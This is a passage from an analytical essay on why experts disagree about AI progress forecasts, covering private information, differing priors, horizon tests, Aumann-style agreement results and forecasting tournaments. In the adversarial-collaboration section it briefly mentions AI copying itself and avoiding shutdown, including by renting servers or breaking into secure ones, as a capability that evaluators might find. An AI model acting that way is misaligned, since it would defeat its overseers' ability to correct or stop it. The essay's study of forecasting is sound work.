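**Shared mistakes.** Suppose the first imaginary panel has the same evidence as before, but everyone misreads it in a way that lowers every forecast by 10 points. D stays at 16 because the gaps between forecasts don't change, but the expected squared crowd error rises from 64 to 164. A researcher would now estimate the private share at 9% instead of 20%, even though nobody's private clue has changed, because the extra error looks as though it came from relying on poor public information.

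Forecasters may have made a mistake of this sort about FrontierMath. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which AI had already passed by the end of 2025. He gives two explanations for his low early forecasts. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Many people looking at the same chart could easily make the same mistakes.

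LEAP's experts also made forecasts that were far too low on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a median forecast of 14% for 2026, but a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that domain experts and superforecasters in an earlier tournament both underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. Repeated misses in one direction suggest a bias, although unexpectedly fast progress over the same few years could also have produced them.

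Barron and colleagues recommend measuring any bias and removing it before using the formulas. Earnings analysts tended to be too optimistic, though by 1993 that bias had disappeared from quarterly forecasts for the largest American companies. A researcher who corrected the AI forecasts for a typical underestimate would find a smaller crowd error and a larger private share, but working out the size of the correction would take many more years of results.

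**Different priors and models.** Suppose nobody on the panel has private evidence, and different priors alone give the forecasts a variance of 16. If the average forecast is off by about 8 points, D and SE match the first column of the table. The researcher would again report that 20% of the information was private, when none of it was.

The LEAP panelists' written reasons suggest that some of their disagreement was of this kind. Murphy and colleagues quote one forecaster who had seen the score jump by around 5 points every couple of months and expected bigger jumps as the score approached 50%. Forecasters at the low end commonly thought that the fastest progress was over and the curve was about to flatten. They were all reading the same public record. Others disagreed about whether language models can do advanced mathematics at all, with one mathematician calling them "linguistic pattern-replication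 machines". Any spread that came from such arguments counts as private information in the 38%.

One way to look for differing priors is to compare each person's answers across questions. If the errors in people's private clues were unrelated from one question to the next, someone whose forecast was too high on one benchmark would be no more likely to be too high on another. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, people who expected HLMI by 2030 also tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. They scored slightly worse than the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This looks more like a general outlook than superior evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because someone who had seen one impressive unreleased model would have reason to raise several forecasts together.

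**Giving the wrong weight to a clue.** People may also trust their own evidence too much. If everyone on the first panel gave the private clue 40% of the weight instead of the correct 20%, D would rise from 16 to 64 and the shared part of the error would fall from 64 to 36. The apparent private share would be 64%, more than three times the true figure. The average forecast would become more accurate, because people would move further from their shared starting point and their extra private mistakes would cancel in the average. The typical individual forecast would become less accurate, since those mistakes don't cancel within a single forecast.

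Copying has the opposite effect. Analysts who adjust their forecasts towards those of their colleagues reduce D, so some of their private information looks public. Barron and colleagues leave open how badly this distorts the estimates. Dishonest forecasts can distort them in either direction, depending on whether forecasters share the same incentive to misreport.

The model cannot represent public news that reaches only some of the forecasters. Barron and colleagues assume that all forecasters have any information that two of them share, and they call this their one strong assumption about the information itself.

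The survey of junior AI professionals accidentally broke this rule. It ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, during which OpenAI announced its o3 model, raising the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that o3 had already beaten the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was roughly 30 points below the eventual score, and the median after it was about 10 points too high.

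The two groups together had a median of 40%, which was almost exactly right because their errors happened to offset each other. A researcher who applied the formulas to the whole survey would find a wide spread and hardly any crowd error, and would conclude that nearly all of the information was private. But a major cause of the spread was a public announcement made after some people had already answered.

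The outcome can be unreliable too. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a major update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The old score is still the right one for judging forecasts made about it. But if the flawed problems made that score harder to predict, they raised the crowd error for reasons unrelated to what anybody knew about AI.

The private share of what the experts knew could be higher or lower than 38%. Differing models and misplaced confidence probably inflated the estimate, while a shared underestimate of progress would have lowered it.

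### Before the outcome is known

We can't yet measure the crowd's error in forecasting HLMI, and we can't estimate the private share from the disagreement, D, alone. D is the private share multiplied by V, so if V is unknown, any amount of disagreement is compatible with any private share.

Forecasters' stated ranges offer a substitute. If forecasters judge their own uncertainty correctly, W equals V, and the private share is D/W. For the experts' FrontierMath forecasts, this gives 57/178, or 32%, which a researcher could have calculated before the end of 2025. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well calibrated the forecasters are.

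In this version of the method, V is the sum of a private part, D, and a shared part that can't be negative. D should therefore never exceed W among people who start from the same prior, use their evidence correctly and state honest ranges. Across LEAP's questions, D and W are nearly equal, which is right at that limit. Taken literally, this would mean that the experts' public information was worth nothing, even though the survey gave them public figures to start from.

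The 2023 AI Impacts survey exceeds the limit. For HLMI, D on the logarithmic scale was about 0.90, while the median answers of 5 years to a 10% chance and 50 years to a 90% chance imply a W of about 0.81. For FAOL, D was 1.23, while the matching answers of 40 and 100 years imply a W of only 0.13. These figures are rough because AI Impacts took the median separately at each probability, so no single respondent need have given both numbers. The HLMI result is close enough to the limit that a better calculation might reverse it, but the FAOL result is not.

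Private information therefore can't explain all of the disagreement about FAOL unless the respondents were far too confident. It could account for all of the spread only if the typical 80% range were about 17 to 290 years instead of 40 to 100, and if the respondents had learned nothing useful from public information.

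## What disagreement at short and long horizons shows

Comparing how much the same forecasters disagree about next year and about the distant future gives some evidence about why they disagree. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, applied this idea to the economy. A bank economist who hears that several large clients are cutting orders learns something about growth this quarter, but almost nothing about growth two years from now. If private news of this sort causes disagreement, forecasters should disagree less about the distant future, but if the cause is different ideas about how fast the economy normally grows, they should disagree about it as much or more.

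### How the test works

Suppose growth tends to return to a long-run average, keeping a fraction φ of its distance from that average each month. A forecaster who puts the average at μ and current growth at x should then forecast, for h months ahead:

**Forecast = μ + φʰ × (x − μ)**

The gap between two forecasters is therefore:

**Gap = φʰ × (gap in x) + (1 − φʰ) × (gap in μ)**

For American GDP growth, Patton and Timmermann estimate φ at 0.89. If A's estimate of current growth is one point higher than B's, and they agree about the long-run average, their forecasts differ by about 0.25 points at 12 months and 0.06 at 24. If they agree about current growth but A's estimate of the long-run average is one point higher, their forecasts differ by 0.11 points at one month, 0.75 at 12 months and 0.94 at 24.

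In Patton and Timmermann's full model, each forecaster gets a noisy reading of the economy, with some of the noise shared and some private. The forecaster then adjusts the forecast towards a personal view of the long run, and adjusts it more at long horizons, where current readings are less useful. They estimated how much private noise and how much difference in long-run views best reproduced the real forecasts.

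The firm Consensus Economics collected those forecasts in a monthly survey of private-sector forecasters, such as Bear Stearns and General Motors, with an average of 26 taking part. For each year from 1991 to 2008, Patton and Timmermann had 24 monthly rounds of forecasts, beginning two years before the year ended. Following the same target year as it approached kept them from mistaking the effect of a calmer economy for the effect of a shorter horizon.

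| Months before the end of the year | Standard deviation of GDP growth forecasts (points) | Standard deviation of inflation forecasts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The steep fall in disagreement during the last twelve months doesn't favor either explanation, because by then much of the year's growth has happened and everyone has seen the same official figures. Longer horizons are more informative because, if only private news separated the forecasters, their forecasts should come together as the horizon lengthens. Instead, the spread levels off at around 0.4 points. The model fitted the growth forecasts almost equally well with no private noise, but without differences in long-run views it fitted badly at every horizon except the shortest.

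Individual forecasters also tended to stay optimistic or pessimistic. Patton and Timmermann sorted them into thirds for each year by how optimistic they were about growth. For forecasts more than a year ahead, those in the most optimistic third had a 66% chance of being in it again the next year, and those in the most pessimistic third had a 58% chance. If rankings were random, both figures would be 33%. Private news would not normally produce this pattern, since a forecaster who hears good news one year is about as likely to hear bad news the next.

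Patton and Timmermann conclude that priors or models matter more than differences in information, though they had too few years of data to separate priors from models. Their evidence is stronger for growth than for inflation. They estimate φ at 0.98 for inflation, so about 63% of a disagreement about the present would survive for two years, and private news could still matter at the longest horizon in the survey. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Learning and Heterogeneity in GDP and Inflation Forecasts*, found a similar contrast across the G7 countries. They used a learning model, in which forecasters start from different beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule as news arrives. Growth forecasts contained little information beyond six quarters, while inflation forecasts still had some predictive value beyond 24 months. So when forecasters disagree about growth two years ahead, hardly any of them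 has information that is worth much at that horizon.

The estimate of private noise is very imprecise. For growth it is zero, but its standard error is six times the estimated spread in long-run views, so the data can't rule out substantial private noise. Private readings are also short-lived in the model, because Patton and Timmermann assume that everyone can use the published Consensus Economics forecasts to work out last month's reading without the private noise. But an AI company can keep a result to itself for much longer than a month.

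### Private evidence about the long run

In *Disagreement Is Far*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected to Patton and Timmermann's conclusion. He accepts that late-breaking news about the economy can't explain much of the disagreement, but argues that forecasters may also have different big-picture information, which leads them to prefer different models. An economist who has spent years studying how countries recover from banking crises has evidence that others lack, and that evidence is as relevant to growth ten years from now as to growth next year. Patton and Timmermann would count the resulting disagreement as a difference in models.

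In *Fundamental Disagreement*, Andrade, Crump and colleagues (2013) show that imperfect information can produce long-run disagreement even when everyone uses the same model. They studied forecasts from about 50 institutions in the Blue Chip Financial Forecasts survey from 1986 to 2013, at horizons ranging from one quarter to 6–11 years. At each horizon they measured disagreement as the average of the ten highest forecasts minus the average of the ten lowest. Disagreement fell with the horizon for output growth, stayed about the same for inflation, and rose for the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the American central bank controls.

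The interest rate is the most instructive of the three because everyone knows its current value. Forecasters can still disagree about its value in ten years, because that depends on the economy's underlying growth rate and the central bank's future inflation target, and nobody observes either directly. In Andrade and colleagues' model, forecasters either see noisy data or update only occasionally, and they have to judge how much of any change is temporary. A forecaster who happens to get a high reading of growth attributes part of it to a lasting trend, and so raises the forecast for every future year.

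This model reproduces the average pattern for all three quantities without giving anyone a different prior. Andrade and colleagues also think it fits forecasters' records better. Earlier research had found that no individual forecaster reliably beats the average, whereas people with better information or a better model should consistently beat the others. The model doesn't reproduce how much long-run disagreement varies over time. Differing priors also explain more easily why the same people stay optimistic for years, since each person's misreadings in this model are random, although a mistaken view of a trend can take a long time to correct.

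Other economists still explain disagreement partly by differing priors. *Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates* uses a newer survey of professional forecasters and reports a "puzzling persistence of disagreement as uncertainty resolves". It attributes this to forecasters having different priors, using different models to interpret public news, and updating at different speeds.

Long-run disagreement therefore rules out much less than Patton and Timmermann suggest. It is evidence against short-lived private news as the main cause, but it could come from either priors that forecasters are slow to revise or private evidence about a slow-moving trend.

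### Applying the test to AI

The test should find a different pattern for AI than for GDP, because AI capabilities accumulate while growth returns to an average. Suppose A has seen an unreleased model that is six months ahead of anything public. If A and B agree about how fast AI improves, A should expect every future milestone about six months earlier than B does, whether it is two years away or twenty. The effect of this head start stays about the same at longer horizons, whereas the effect of news about GDP fades. The head start would therefore explain only six months of the twelve-year gap between A and B in the original example. To explain the rest, the unreleased model would have to change A's mind about the speed of future progress.

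Uncertainty about AI should grow with the horizon, because more unforeseen things can happen. If disagreement came only from head starts, it should make up a smaller share of the total variance for later years. LEAP's panelists gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for several target years at once, so Murphy and colleagues could calculate that share for each year.

| Expert forecast | Target year | Middle half of the pooled forecasts | Top of that range divided by the bottom | Between-forecaster share of variance |
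|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles | 2027 | 2.7% to 20.1% | 7.4 | 47% |
| | 2030 | 6.9% to 46.2% | 6.7 | 47% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs | 2027 | 1.1% to 6.8% | 6.2 | 59% |
| | 2030 | 2.4% to 15.7% | 6.5 | 59% |
| | 2040 | 8.4% to 53.8% | 6.4 | 52% |

In percentage points, the range for drugs is eight times as wide in 2040 as in 2027, but the middle forecast also grows ninefold. Gaps in percentage points widen as forecasts rise, even if relative disagreement stays the same. If A always expects twice as much as B, they are 2 points apart when they forecast 4% and 2%, and 20 points apart when they forecast 40% and 20%. Dividing the top of the range by the bottom, which amounts to using a log scale, removes this effect, and for drugs that ratio hardly changes.

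Forecasts in percentages also can't exceed 100%, so as AI-discovered drugs gain market share, the highest forecasts have less room to rise and the lowest catch up. Odds, the percentage divided by what remains of 100%, account for this ceiling as well as the floor at zero. In odds, the top of the range for drugs is 6.6 times the bottom in 2027 and 12.7 times in 2040. Whether the experts' forecasts spread out over time therefore depends on the scale used.

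Shares of variance are less sensitive to this problem, because growth and the ceiling affect D and W together. The shares still depend on how Murphy and colleagues turned each person's three percentiles into a full distribution.

The clearest result is for the percentage of American work hours in which people use generative AI. The standard deviation of the pooled forecasts rises from 5.7 points for 2025 to 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030, and the between-forecaster share rises from 35% to 47% over the same period. All the panelists had seen the same estimate of current use, and the 2025 forecasts looked only about six months ahead. If private knowledge of the present had been the main cause of disagreement, the between-forecaster share should have fallen at longer horizons.

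The other two questions are harder to interpret. Between 2030 and 2040, the share for autonomous rides doesn't change and the share for drugs falls by seven points. The fall could come from private news, since most drugs on sale by 2030 were in development when the panel answered, and some panelists may have known more about them than others. But a head start's share shrinks only if uncertainty grows, and the pooled range for both questions stayed about the same on the log scale, so steady shares are weak evidence here.

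A survey of economists and AI experts, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, largely avoids the problem of growing quantities because its questions were about figures such as GDP growth and unemployment. The between-forecaster share was higher for 2050 than for 2030 on all five of its economic questions. It rose from 16% to 27% for GDP growth, from 15% to 28% for unemployment, and from 14% to 52% for the percentage of adults in the labor force. Short-lived private news would produce the opposite pattern. Some of the disagreement may have little to do with AI, since people also differ about aging and immigration.

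These results make it unlikely that experts disagree about the 2030s and 2040s mainly because some of them have seen the next model. But Hanson's objection still applies. A researcher who has run dozens of unpublished experiments on how performance improves with computing power has private evidence about the speed of progress. Disagreement caused by that evidence would grow with the horizon, just as disagreement caused by different priors would.

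### The same panelists nine months later

Whether individuals keep their views over time is harder to test for AI, because few panels have asked the same people the same question twice. LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040 is an exception. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered it both times stayed within one level of their first forecast on Silver's scale.

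This may not show strong persistence, because people can land near their earlier answer by chance when most answers are close together. The question covered only levels 5 to 10, and the experts' average was about 8 both times. If forecasts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.63 levels across people, 74% would stay within one level even if everyone's second answer were unrelated to their first. With a standard deviation of one level, only 52% would do so by chance, and 74% would be a sign of real persistence.

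The group averages converged somewhat, with experts starting 0.36 of a level above superforecasters and ending 0.17 above them. The experts also became more alike in one respect, as the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters may have learned from public releases what some experts already knew. But the gap between the groups could also have narrowed if both had started with the same information and superforecasters had been slower to believe that the recent pace would last.

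Sorting the panelists into thirds, as Patton and Timmermann did, would be more informative than counting how many stayed within one level. If most of the people in the top third in 2025 were still there in 2026, they would have remained more optimistic than the other panelists through nine months of model releases. Anything they had privately known about those models would have become public by then, so the remaining disagreement would have to come from newer private evidence, private evidence about longer trends, or differences in priors and forecasting models.

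A third round would also help separate learning from noise, which Sarma and colleagues suggest is one of the main benefits of asking the same panel repeatedly. With only two rounds, a panelist who goes from level 7 to level 9 after a careless reading of the question looks the same as one who has learned something. In a third round, the careless reader will probably drop back, while the one who has learned something will tend to stay at 9.

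LEAP could come closer to the original test by asking about a single year, such as 2030, every six months until it arrives. Its existing forecasts for 2027 and 2040 differ in more than how far away they are, since different drugs will be on sale under different rules. Economists already have some of the data for such a test. *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, by Binder, McElroy and Sheng, uses a European Central Bank survey in which forecasters give full probability distributions for one to five years ahead, so both D and W can be measured at each horizon. An AI panel could also ask its members each time whether they had used unreleased models or seen unpublished results. Private news would be the likely cause if the members who had seen them differed from the rest only until the results came out, but not if they still differed a year later.

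## What happens when forecasters share their reasons

A more direct way to find out how much disagreement comes from private information is to let forecasters share what they know and see how much closer their forecasts get.

### Why agreement should follow

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that A knows B's forecast, B knows that A knows it, A knows that B knows that, and so on without end. Aumann thought two people could make their forecasts common knowledge by telling them to each other, as long as they trusted each other.

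Suppose A and B share a prior, and it is common knowledge that A says 30% and B says 50%. In every situation compatible with what is common knowledge, A has evidence that leads to 30%, so the event's chance across all those situations is also 30%. The same reasoning about B gives 50%. But a single prior can't give the event two different chances across the same set of situations, so the two forecasts can't both be common knowledge.

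Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that people will eventually agree just by taking turns announcing their forecasts and updating on what they hear, as long as each person's evidence can take only a finite number of forms.

Suppose nine scenarios are equally likely, and HLMI arrives by 2035 only in scenarios 3 and 4. Forecaster A's evidence shows whether the true scenario is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Forecaster B's evidence shows whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows what kind of evidence the other has, but not what it showed. The true scenario is 1, so A initially puts the probability of HLMI by 2035 at one in three, and B puts it at two in four.

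| Speaker | Forecast | What the listener can work out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | It isn't 7, 8 or 9, because A would have said 0% |
| B | 50% | It isn't 5 or 6, because B would have said 0% |
| A | 33% | It isn't 4, because A would now be certain and would have said 100% |
| B | 33% | They agree |

A's forecast stays the same throughout, but B learns something when A states it a second time, because by then A has heard B's forecast of 50% and has not changed their own.

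Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also constructed examples in which two people repeat the same conflicting forecasts for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), proved that any finite exchange of forecasts could come from two perfectly rational people, unless one of them claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. So a long, stubborn argument doesn't prove that either person was irrational.

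Such arguments should be rare, however. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people with a common prior will very probably come within ε of each other's estimates after exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. Coming within ten percentage points therefore takes on the order of a hundred bits, however much each of them knows.

Two forecasters can agree on a number without combining what they know. Suppose an event will happen if two coins match and not otherwise, and A has seen one coin and B the other. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately, though they could work out the answer by sharing what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are exceptional. Usually different evidence leads to different forecasts, so each person can infer the other's evidence from the forecast.

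To judge how much weight a forecast deserves, a listener needs to know what sort of evidence the forecaster has. In an example from Aumann, two people toss a coin that is equally likely to have any bias. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, and so should someone who has seen three heads and a tail. A listener who hears only the forecast can't tell how many tosses it is based on. Likewise, a forecast of HLMI in 2032 could come from one impressive demonstration or from years of experiments, and listeners could tell which if forecasters gave their reasons as well as their dates.

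### If people start from different priors

Aumann recognized that his theorem could be used to argue against its own assumption, since people who respect each other do "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He didn't think this argument was conclusive, because A can respect B's intelligence and still suspect that B is systematically biased.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have personal tastes but not personal probabilities, even though standard decision theory derives both separately for each person. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, quotes what Morris considered perhaps the strongest argument against common priors. The argument is that people who shared a prior could never publicly disagree about anything, but people plainly do, so a theory that assumes a common prior will fail to explain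 important features of the world.

Forecasters who start with different priors can share all their evidence and still disagree. Suppose A starts with odds of two to one that HLMI will arrive by 2040, and B with odds of one to two. If they see the same evidence and agree on how strong it is, A's odds will always be four times B's. Overwhelming evidence would still bring both close to 0% or both close to 100%, but the evidence about HLMI is much weaker than that.

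Lederman warns against inferring different priors from every lasting disagreement. Aumann's proof also requires everyone to know which prior they share and how the others update on evidence, and to know that everyone else knows this. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior but continue to disagree because they lack some of this knowledge. Halpern and Kets (2014) show in *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors* that people with the same prior can also reach different beliefs after hearing the same message, because they interpret it differently. If a company announces that its model did "autonomous research", one forecaster may imagine a month's work and another an afternoon's.

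In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) accept that different priors can explain lasting disagreement, but ask whether people can honestly defend the priors this would require. They think the most likely difference is that people each assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Because people criticize others for making this kind of assumption, Cowen and Hanson tentatively call most disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break rules of reasoning they expect others to follow. Most of these people aren't lying, and many are deceiving themselves.

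This criticism would apply to A for dismissing B as complacent, or to B for dismissing A as taken in by hype, without evidence of being the better judge. It wouldn't apply if A had a better record on similar questions, but then B ought to defer to that record too. Hanson (2006) adds that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. If A is optimistic only because of an early job at a fast-growing software company, and B could just as easily have had that job, A has little reason to trust that optimism.

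### What the theory predicts

Suppose A's and B's forecasts are twelve years apart, with private information causing nine years of the gap and different priors the other three. If they describe all of their evidence and believe each other, the gap should shrink to three years. If only a third of the private information gets across, the gap should shrink by three years, to nine. More generally:

**Share of the gap that closes = share caused by private information × share of that information that gets across**

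Private information passes between forecasters only if one shares it and the other believes it. If a discussion closes 10% of the gap between two forecasts, private information may have caused a tenth of the gap and all been shared, or it may have caused the whole gap and hardly been shared. Continued disagreement is therefore good evidence against private information only when the forecasters could speak freely and had reason to trust each other. Agreement after a discussion is also ambiguous, because forecasters may have found a mistake in their models or given way out of politeness.

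*Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson, 2002) offers another test, based on the direction of disagreement. If two people share a prior, neither can publicly predict whether the other's next forecast will be higher or lower than their own. If B has just named 2044 and everyone knows that A will again name an earlier year, either they have different priors or A isn't making full use of B's forecast.

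### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest relevant exchange from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. (A post by Hadshar, discussed below, reverses these two numbers.) Over four stages, participants refined their individual forecasts and written reasons in teams, and each team summarized its members' main arguments.

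Rewarding accuracy was difficult because many of the outcomes were decades away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback comes so slowly. For long-run questions, the organizers instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good written reasons, to encourage people to share arguments that would improve others' accuracy.

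For one question, forecasters predicted when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. This is a much easier milestone than HLMI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the final forecasts and, for two of the groups, how the standard deviation of people's median dates changed during the tournament.

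| Group | People answering | Median date | Median 90% range | Change in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 | Down 38% |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 | Not reported |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 | Up 35% |

Since D is a variance, these changes mean disagreement fell by about 62% among superforecasters and rose by about 82% among AI experts. The fall is roughly what we would expect if each superforecaster had held some private information and shared it. But they might also have corrected hasty first answers, or moved towards their teammates for the sake of agreement. The rise among AI experts may mean very little, because a single changed answer can have a large effect in a group of nine.

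After four months, the superforecasters' median was still 14 years later than the experts'. That gap isn't large compared with the stated uncertainty, since the superforecasters' 90% range begins 11 years before the experts' median. Still, if either group had believed that the other had much better evidence, it should have moved most of the way towards the other's median.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views across the tournament. They consider this puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if people were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought and had little fear of being proved wrong about the distant future. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, which fits this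 explanation but would also fit an honest belief that AI will become dangerous only after passing some threshold decades away.

The same paper found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range risk forecasts. So the forecasts were probably not common knowledge, even though reciprocal scoring gave everyone a reason to learn what the others thought. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups later performed about equally on 38 near-term questions, so neither had an obvious reason to defer to the other on the basis of accuracy.

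Some of the views people defended may not have been settled, since their answers still depended on the wording of the question after months of discussion. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

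### The adversarial collaboration

The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive exchange. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Its definition of such a catastrophe covered extinction and unrecoverable collapse. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the institute chose participants for their opposing views, the group was not a representative sample of expert opinion.

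Over eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

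The gap closed by about a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. Even the smaller figure overstates the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4's release. They could have learned about that from public news without talking to a skeptic.

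The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds and would usually be known by 2030. For each one, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and what they would then believe. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

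One reason the effects are so small is that a person's current forecast must equal the average of their possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a concerned participant whose forecast is 25% thinks a reassuring result has a 20% chance of appearing. If that result would lower the forecast to 6.2%, its absence must raise it to 29.7%. When both sides give a crux the same chance of coming true, they should expect the gap between their forecasts to stay the same on average, unless the answer would reverse which side has the higher forecast. They can expect a crux to bring them closer only if they disagree about the near future and would change their minds when one side turned out to be right.

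If the concerned group had known of unpublished results showing that AI was about to become much more capable, the two groups should have made very different forecasts for 2030, and learning the outcomes should have been likely to settle much of their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute found instead that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities weren't strong cruxes. Private evidence about what happens after 2030 could still separate the groups, and so could better questions. A commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that "avoiding shutdown" might mean renting servers from several companies or breaking into secure ones, which is much harder.

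The institute thought that most of the remaining disagreement came from differences in long-term expectations and general worldview. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. In the terms used here, these are differences in priors and models. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem.

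The collaboration dealt with risk more than dates. The two groups gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. But they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with a median of 2450 for the skeptics and 2045 for the concerned. Two people could agree exactly on when HLMI will arrive and still disagree about when AI will displace humans, so the collaboration is only indirect evidence about why timelines differ.

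### How private information could survive a debate

The failure to converge would be weaker evidence about private information if participants had not tried hard enough. The institute considers insufficient effort unlikely, given the hours they worked and how well they understood each other. The skeptics put in the most time and hardly changed their forecasts. More time might have helped the concerned group, but someone who knows an important fact can usually state it in much less than 31 hours.

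The forecasters may have kept disagreeing because they had too much evidence to explain. A researcher's view of AI progress may rest on hundreds of papers and experiments. But *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that exchanging estimates takes little communication even when exchanging all the evidence would be impractical. Given Aaronson's result, the volume of evidence is a weak defense of continued disagreement between people who share a prior and trust each other, though the estimate they agree on could still be wrong.

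Forecasters may still disagree after sharing their reasons because some of their knowledge is tacit. An engineer who has trained many models may have a reliable sense of which problems will soon be solved without being able to explain it. The engineer can still give a date, but listeners can't easily tell whether it reflects experience or just enthusiasm. A record of accurate forecasts would help, though few people have one for events decades away.

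Employees of AI companies may know of results they aren't allowed to describe, so confidentiality leaves the most room for private information to sustain disagreement. But these employees could still give a date without revealing the results, and a listener who trusted them should then move a long way towards it. Secrecy can preserve a large gap between forecasts only if it also stops employees from giving honest ones, or if listeners don't know how much evidence the employees have or doubt that they are judging it fairly.

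Cowen and Hanson show that if two people each see only a small chance that the other is dishonest or confused, their remaining disagreement must be small too. The collaboration's participants did treat some people's opinions as evidence. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. Yet the members of each group barely moved towards the forecasts of the eleven people in the other, who had already spent weeks explaining what they knew.

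## How different models turn the same data into different dates

New public evidence can push forecasters further apart if they interpret it differently. In *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, Kandel and Pearson (1995) found unusually heavy stock trading after companies announced their quarterly earnings, even when share prices hardly moved. Investors all saw the same figures, and if they had all drawn the same conclusion, few would have had a reason to trade. Some analysts' forecasts also moved apart or swapped places after an announcement, which is hard to explain if the analysts interpreted it in the same way.

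Suppose forecasters A and B both expect automated coding in 2034, give or take four years. (Automated coding here means that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) A new public measurement then comes out, and extending its trend gives 2030. A takes this at face value. B thinks such extrapolations come out eight years too early, because the test tasks are tidier than real work, and so reads the same measurement as pointing to 2038. If both give their reading as much weight as their old forecast, A moves to 2032 and B to 2036. More generally, if w is the weight they give the news:

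**New gap = (1 − w) × old gap + w × gap between their readings**

If two people interpret the news the same way, the last term is zero and the gap can only shrink. In this example the old gap was zero and the readings are eight years apart, so the new gap is four years. A and B have also each become more confident, and the typical error they expect has fallen from 4 years to 2.8. D has risen from 0 to 4 and W has fallen from 16 to 8, although neither A nor B has any private information. More measurements of the same kind would push the gap towards eight years, because only real automation, or its failure to arrive, could show who was right about the bias.

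### From a task length to a date

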